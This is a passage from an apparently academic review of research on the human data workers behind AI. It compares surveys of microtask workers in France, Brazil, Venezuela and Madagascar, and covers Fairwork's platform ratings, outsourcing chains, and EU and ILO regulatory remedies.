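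The article uses Gray and Suri's three groups of workers to explain why registrations reveal so little. "Experimentalists" try a platform and soon leave, "regulars" work on and off, and "always-on" workers treat it as a full-time job. DiPLab's interviews found similar differences in France. A nurse did quick tasks in all her breaks, while an administrative secretary dropped out soon after registering and returned when the platform sent a reminder. But the three French totals come from different methods and do not measure these groups. The article warns against adding the totals together or treating one as part of another.

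The later four-country study does not keep to that caution. It describes France as having "around 260,000 workers", although the original figure counted registrations. The number helps show how many people a platform can call on when a client has a large order, but it is not directly comparable to, say, the number of people driving for Uber.

### Workers in four countries

Casilli, Tubaro and their co-authors compared France with Brazil, Venezuela and Madagascar. The table combines their results with more exact percentages for Brazil from Tubaro and colleagues' Latin American study.

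| | France | Brazil | Venezuela | Madagascar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 2018 | 2023 | 2020–22 | 2021–22 |
| Questionnaires | 908 | 477 | 283 | 296 |
| Source of respondents | Foule Factory | Microworkers | Microworkers, Clickworker | Local companies |
| Gender | Mostly women | 64% women | Two thirds men | Over two thirds men |
| Age | Almost two thirds aged 25–44 | 71% under 35 | 70% under 35 | Nine in ten under 35 |
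| University or other higher education | Two in five | 43% | Over half | Three quarters |
| Role of data work | Extra income for over two thirds | Main income for 34% | Main income for three quarters | Job with a company |

Casilli and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in who is short of money in each country. Venezuela's economic collapse hurt almost everyone, and platforms pay in dollars, so even highly educated people turned to platform work. Young men with technical training were well placed to cope with old computers, power cuts and the black market in currency. In Brazil and France, the work attracts people who have a computer but lack a good enough job, including many mothers. More than one in five French respondents lived below the poverty line.

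In the Brazilian sample, almost two in five women depended entirely on platforms for their income, compared with just over one in five men. The women also earned slightly more from platforms than the men did, partly because they logged in more often, for short spells during the working day.

The explanation is plausible for the three countries where DiPLab recruited people through platforms. Argentina, which the Latin American study also covers, offers some further support because it too was in economic crisis and 70% of respondents there were men, though most were supplementing a local income and many saved the dollars. Madagascar is harder to compare because DiPLab surveyed the staff of local companies, as few people there can work online from home. The large share of young male graduates may partly reflect whom those companies chose to hire.

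### Isolation and mutual help

For *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Gray and Suri, with Ming Yin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, asked more than 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers which other workers they were in touch with. A large share seemed to work alone, but the rest formed a substantial network, even though platforms deal with workers one by one.

Irani and Silberman describe such contacts on worker-run forums, where workers recommended tasks, taught newcomers, advised clients on badly designed jobs and sometimes lent each other money. Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* reports that only some workers saw Amazon's banner about the closure, and that most of the workers the author met were hearing the news from one another.

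DiPLab found that, of the four countries, workers were most isolated in France, where they were least likely to use online groups to help each other. The country's largest forum on earning money online had nevertheless collected more than 150,000 messages over nine years. In Brazil, 22% of respondents took part in online groups, mostly as readers.

Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality in the Latin American survey to be in contact with other data workers, and they started many of the groups that Spanish speakers in other countries came to rely on. One founder, aged 18, wanted to help people new to Microworkers and get help in return. Members passed on suitable tasks and worked out together what clients wanted, even though they competed for the same jobs.

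Venezuelans probably cooperate more than French workers because they live on this income rather than earning a little extra, which gives them a stronger reason to look for advice. They also face problems that others can help them solve, such as getting paid in a usable currency. The results from Mechanical Turk are not directly comparable, because Gray and Suri's team mapped links between individual workers, whereas DiPLab asked people about their contacts and use of groups.

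DiPLab recruits respondents by posting its questionnaire as a paid task, which affects all of these comparisons. People who log in often are the most likely to see the task, and those who have given up hardly appear in the results. The share of Venezuelans who live mainly on data work is therefore probably lower among all registered workers than among respondents. Tubaro and her co-authors accept that "notions of statistical representativeness hardly apply", because nobody knows the full population of platform workers.

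Tubaro's team used the same questionnaire across Latin America so that it could at least compare countries. The wording was therefore consistent, but the timing was not, since many Venezuelans answered during the pandemic and the Brazilians answered in 2023. When the team recontacted its earlier Microworkers respondents in 2022, it found high turnover, though less in Venezuela and Argentina than elsewhere in the region.

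## Graham's global labour market and Tubaro's AI supply chains

DiPLab compares data workers country by country, while Mark Graham and his colleagues at Oxford ask what happens when workers in these countries compete with one another. Graham describes a "planetary labour market", in which a client in London can give a remote task to someone in Nairobi or Manila. Most of the clients are in rich countries and most of the workers in poorer ones. Fairwork, the project Graham directs, points out that language, time zones and internet access still affect who can compete for which job.

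### Too many workers, too little protection

Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Networked but Commodified*, studied this market in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. In 2014 and 2015 they interviewed 125 workers and 27 officials, NGO staff and platform representatives. They also surveyed 656 workers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa by offering a $3 job on two of the largest platforms. The response rate was 30% on one platform and 7% on the other.

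Graham's team had already shown how crowded the market was. On the largest platform in April 2016, about 1.78 million people had a searchable profile, but only 199,000 had ever billed an hour or earned a dollar. In Kenya, 1,500 out of 21,700 had done so. The researchers count everyone else as oversupply, which probably overstates it, since some people sign up and never look for work. But those who did find work also faced competition, and survey respondents spent an average of 16 unpaid hours a week looking and applying for jobs. The chief executive of a major platform told the researchers that there was "almost no floor" to pay for unskilled jobs.

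As independent contractors, these workers also lacked legal protection. One major platform told clients that they could end a contract at any time without notice. Jayson, in the Philippines, said his online jobs were much the same as office work, except that Philippine labour law did not protect him. Few workers could afford health insurance, and most of the countries had no functioning public health service.

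Friends and relatives made up for some of this. About half of the respondents had joined their first platform after hearing about it from someone they knew. A third had passed paid work on to other people in the previous week, mostly through personal or local contacts. David, a transcriber in Kenya, split recordings into ten-minute pieces, shared them out and checked the results before sending them to the client. But one friend he had hired emailed the client to say that David was incapable.

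Wood and colleagues explain these findings with two meanings of "embeddedness" that they trace to the economic historian Karl Polanyi. The workers were embedded in personal networks, where trust helped them get the work done, but not in the laws and customs, such as guaranteed sick pay, that stop companies from treating labour like any other commodity. The survey probably overstates how many workers subcontract, because it invited only people who had done at least five hours of paid work or collected five reviews.

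The respondents' jobs ranged from data entry to programming, so the study mixes micro-work with freelancing, a combination that Tubaro and colleagues objected to in 2020. Their example was the Online Labour Index, which Otto Kässi and Vili Lehdonvirta developed at Oxford to track online job postings. It puts data entry in the same category as customer service and tech support. Tubaro and her co-authors accept that such an index helps measure the size and growth of online work, but they argue that it obscures the connection with AI. They do not mention Graham's studies here, but the same problem arises. David's transcripts, for example, might have trained speech software or merely recorded a meeting. This uncertainty does not weaken Wood and colleagues' findings on competition and legal protection, which affect him either way.

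### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork tries to improve these conditions by publishing scores for companies. It gives up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and a company cannot earn the second point without the first. For pay, a company earns the first point if it ensures that workers are paid on time for all completed work, and the second if they earn at least the local minimum wage. Researchers study the company's contracts and policies, survey workers and ask managers for evidence. They award points only for clear evidence, so a low score can reflect missing information as well as bad conditions.

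Fairwork (2025) scored 16 platforms in its *Cloudwork Ratings*, drawing on a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries.

| Score out of 10 | Platforms |
|---|---|
| 8 | ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated |
| 7 | Creative Words, Terawork |
| 5 | Prolific |
| 4 | SoyFreelancer |
| 3 | Appen |
| 2 | Fiverr, Remotasks |
| 1 | Clickworker, PeoplePerHour, Upwork |
| 0 | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer, Microworkers |

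The platforms best known for data work scored poorly. Microworkers and Clickworker, where DiPLab found its Venezuelan respondents, scored 0 and 1 respectively, and neither Appen nor Mechanical Turk earned the minimum-wage point. Across all the platforms, 31% of the workers surveyed had gone unpaid at least once. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service. Companies will evidently rewrite their rules under scrutiny, but Fairwork cautioned that it still had to check whether workers benefited.

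Fairwork also assesses companies that supply data work to AI developers, beginning with its report on Sama, which has offices in East Africa. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian company whose staff work remotely, mostly from Ukraine. Tinkogroup made 15 changes, including better contracts and health protections, but Fairwork (2026) found that workers earned less than its living-wage estimates and had no paid leave.

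### Chains of companies

Fairwork scores one company at a time, but a task may pass through several companies before it reaches a worker. To account for this, Tubaro extended embeddedness in *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?* (2021) to include ties of ownership and control between firms. If a platform only matches clients with workers, these ties are weak and the workers have to manage on their own. If the platform is part of a chain of outsourcing companies, which Tubaro calls "deep embeddedness", workers face tighter constraints but get higher rewards. David had many personal ties, but he would still be disembedded from the firms he worked for if a platform only matched him with clients.

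*Where does AI come from?* describes a French worker who, much like J., checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American company that owned the assistant obtained the work through a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website and used a Spanish subcontractor to recruit the worker, while a contractor in Italy managed the day-to-day work. Tubaro and her colleagues call such arrangements "deep labour", comparing the layers of companies to the layers of a neural network in deep learning. These companies train and supervise workers without formally employing them. A worker with a complaint might have to find out which of five businesses was responsible. The example shows how complicated a chain can become, but not how many data workers are in chains like this.

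### France, Madagascar and Venezuela

The same paper compares how AI companies obtain data work from three countries. For France, the researchers reused their Foule Factory survey and interviews. In Madagascar, they surveyed workers, interviewed 215 people and observed work at four companies. For Venezuela, they drew on a wider study of Spain and Latin America with 2,428 questionnaires and 58 interviews. They also spoke to managers of three companies in Egypt. Because the methods varied, the researchers treat each country as a separate case and do not make strict statistical comparisons.

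| | France | Madagascar | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Near the AI companies, usually disembedded | Distant but embedded | Distant and largely disembedded |
| Who organises the work | Platforms, sometimes through chains of subcontractors | Mostly local companies with offices and staff | International platforms |
| Main functions observed | Preparation, with verification through chains | Preparation, verification and impersonation | Preparation |
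| Main problems | Low, irregular pay and isolation | Short contracts, late pay and wages that lag behind inflation | Very low pay and intense competition |

"Near" refers to language and culture as well as distance. French companies look for workers in Madagascar partly because it is a former French colony where about a quarter of the people speak French. The French platform that DiPLab studied accepts only residents of France. Some tasks are therefore open to only a small part of the world's workers.

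Preparation is common in all three countries. A client that wants thousands of varied photographs or recordings does not need to know the people who make them. Verification and impersonation more often involve confidential information, so clients prefer longer relationships with companies they trust. The researchers found people on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, watching footage from French shops whose "smart" cameras were supposed to spot shoplifters automatically.

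Clients may want discretion, but they do not always pay for formal employment to get it. In Madagascar, the team also observed impersonation in informal businesses, where a highly rated platform worker shares tasks among friends and relatives, often in a living room, much like David's arrangement in Kenya.

Venezuelans did some of the lowest-paid work, earning $0.50 to $1.50 for solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A set of selfies for face-recognition software paid $3 to $5, but workers worried about how else companies might use their images. One platform temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because of complaints about quality. Tubaro and colleagues blame any quality problems on poor equipment and infrastructure. Graham's account of oversupply fits the competition Venezuelans faced, but the limit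 made that competition worse by excluding them from jobs they could have done.

### Graham's typology of data work

Graham's recent research has moved closer to Tubaro's. In *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024), Graham and his co-authors say they want to build on Tubaro, Casilli and Coville's three functions. They add an account of the organisations that do the work and the order in which they do it.

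They sort these organisations into six types according to whether the workers are employees, whether the organisation specialises in AI data, and whether it is part of the AI company. For example, Mechanical Turk was a general platform for independent workers, while Sama is a specialist company with its own employees and UHRS is an internal platform. This typology distinguishes between workers whom the term "ghost work" groups together. They also describe a "pipeline" that runs from collecting and organising data to labelling it and evaluating the finished model, where mistakes at one stage can cause problems later.

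Muldoon and colleagues complain that existing research, including the 2020 paper, sometimes confuses collecting, organising and labelling data. This is only partly fair to Tubaro and colleagues, who clearly distinguished generating data from labelling it but did not treat organising it as a separate stage. Muldoon and colleagues' newer definition covers preparing data and evaluating a model's output, so it has no obvious place for people who secretly do the work of an algorithm, such as the Malagasy camera watchers.

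In her 2026 introduction, Tubaro in turn cites Muldoon and colleagues' typology for the term "AI data work". She includes content moderation in the term, whereas they exclude moderators whose decisions do not feed into AI.

### Whether an employment contract helps

Tubaro and colleagues argue that the underlying cause of data workers' problems is their exclusion from the wealth of the lead firms, the companies that sell AI products. Much research on platforms instead blames the lack of an employment contract. Lead firms employ well-paid engineers but buy data work from outside. Data workers therefore cannot claim a share of the profits they help to create, and their suppliers must compete for orders. This exclusion affects suppliers' employees as well as independent contractors.

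Madagascar provides the best evidence for this argument, but also the main reason to qualify it. Employees there have insecure jobs despite their contracts, because their employers are often short of money and depend on foreign orders. But their pay is steadier than that of platform workers, and they have office computers, colleagues to learn from and a limited chance of promotion. The researchers attribute much of this to long relationships between the local companies and their clients. Since the same workers have both employment contracts and longer projects, the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

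Muldoon and colleagues found similar stability at Sama. In April and May 2023 they visited three of its centres in Nairobi, Kenya, and Gulu, Uganda, and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Many workers had worked there for at least three to five years. Sama recorded their skills and could quickly assign trained people to difficult jobs, such as labelling laser scans. Sama is one company, and it presents itself as socially responsible, so other employers may keep their staff for less time. But the paper explains how an AI company can hire several suppliers, rank them against one another and reward the best. This supports Tubaro's argument that a supplier's employees remain exposed to the lead firm's power.

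Pay is harder to interpret. Malagasy data workers earn about as much as people in other local outsourcing jobs, which have long included call centres. Tubaro and colleagues could reply that call-centre workers are also excluded from their clients' profits, but a simpler explanation is that wages in Madagascar are low. A proper test of the claim would need to compare outsourced workers with people doing the same tasks inside an AI company in the same country, which neither paper does. Exclusion from lead firms is a plausible reason why both employees and contractors earn little, but a contract still seems to make a real difference to their security.

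### Three remedies

The European Union has concentrated on workers' legal status. It passed a platform work directive in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive presumes that people are employees when the facts show that a platform controls them, and it gives self-employed workers some rights over automated decisions. Fairwork welcomed it because it covers online work, whereas laws in countries such as Spain and Chile mainly deal with jobs like delivery.

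But the directive applies only to work done in the EU. It may help people in France, but not Venezuelans, and the Malagasy company staff are already employees. Tubaro warns that firms may respond to stronger rights in rich countries by sending tasks to places with weaker protection. Image labelling would be easy to move, but work that needs French regional accents would be harder. The ILO's proposals for a convention on platform work, published in early 2025, would reach further. They would normally apply the law of the country where the work is done, but would also let governments exclude "limited categories" of workers and platforms.

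Fairwork can assess companies in any country without waiting for new laws. The platforms in its 2025 ratings had made 56 changes since July 2023, compared with 17 in the previous report. But a large company can ignore a bad score, and Fairwork concludes that self-regulation is not enough. A supplier that wants to raise wages may also be unable to raise them much unless its clients pay more. That could be why Tinkogroup improved its contracts while wages stayed below the living-wage estimates.

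Tubaro and colleagues therefore recommend making lead firms responsible for labour and human rights throughout their supply chains, alongside changes to labour law and support for economic development. France already has such a law for large multinationals. This approach suits deep labour because a company could not escape its duties by adding another subcontractor. It would also require companies to know who does their data work, which they currently reveal little about. According to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which data-labelling services they used.

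The EU passed its own due diligence directive in 2024 but has since weakened it. Under changes that the European Parliament and member states agreed in December 2025, it will cover only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They will not have to comply until July 2029. Tubaro and her co-authors had suggested adapting such laws to cover small AI start-ups, but the EU has moved in the opposite direction. The biggest technology companies should still be covered.

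Scoring and legal duties could reinforce each other. In *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*, Fairwork offers companies its evaluations as a way to prepare for due diligence laws. Fairwork is now a separate non-profit and runs a certification programme for AI supply chains. Lead firms facing legal penalties would have more reason to choose suppliers with good ratings, though the EU's delay makes this less urgent.

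Neither remedy would necessarily give data workers a larger share of AI companies' wealth. In a country with a very low minimum wage, workers could still earn little even if the lead firm respected local labour law and its supplier earned both of Fairwork's points for pay. In 2026, Tubaro proposed that countries in the Global South address this by coordinating their development strategies and keeping more of the knowledge their workers produce. In the same book, the ILO researcher Uma Rani argues that this would take ambitious public investment, because platforms alone mostly absorb spare labour into insecure jobs.
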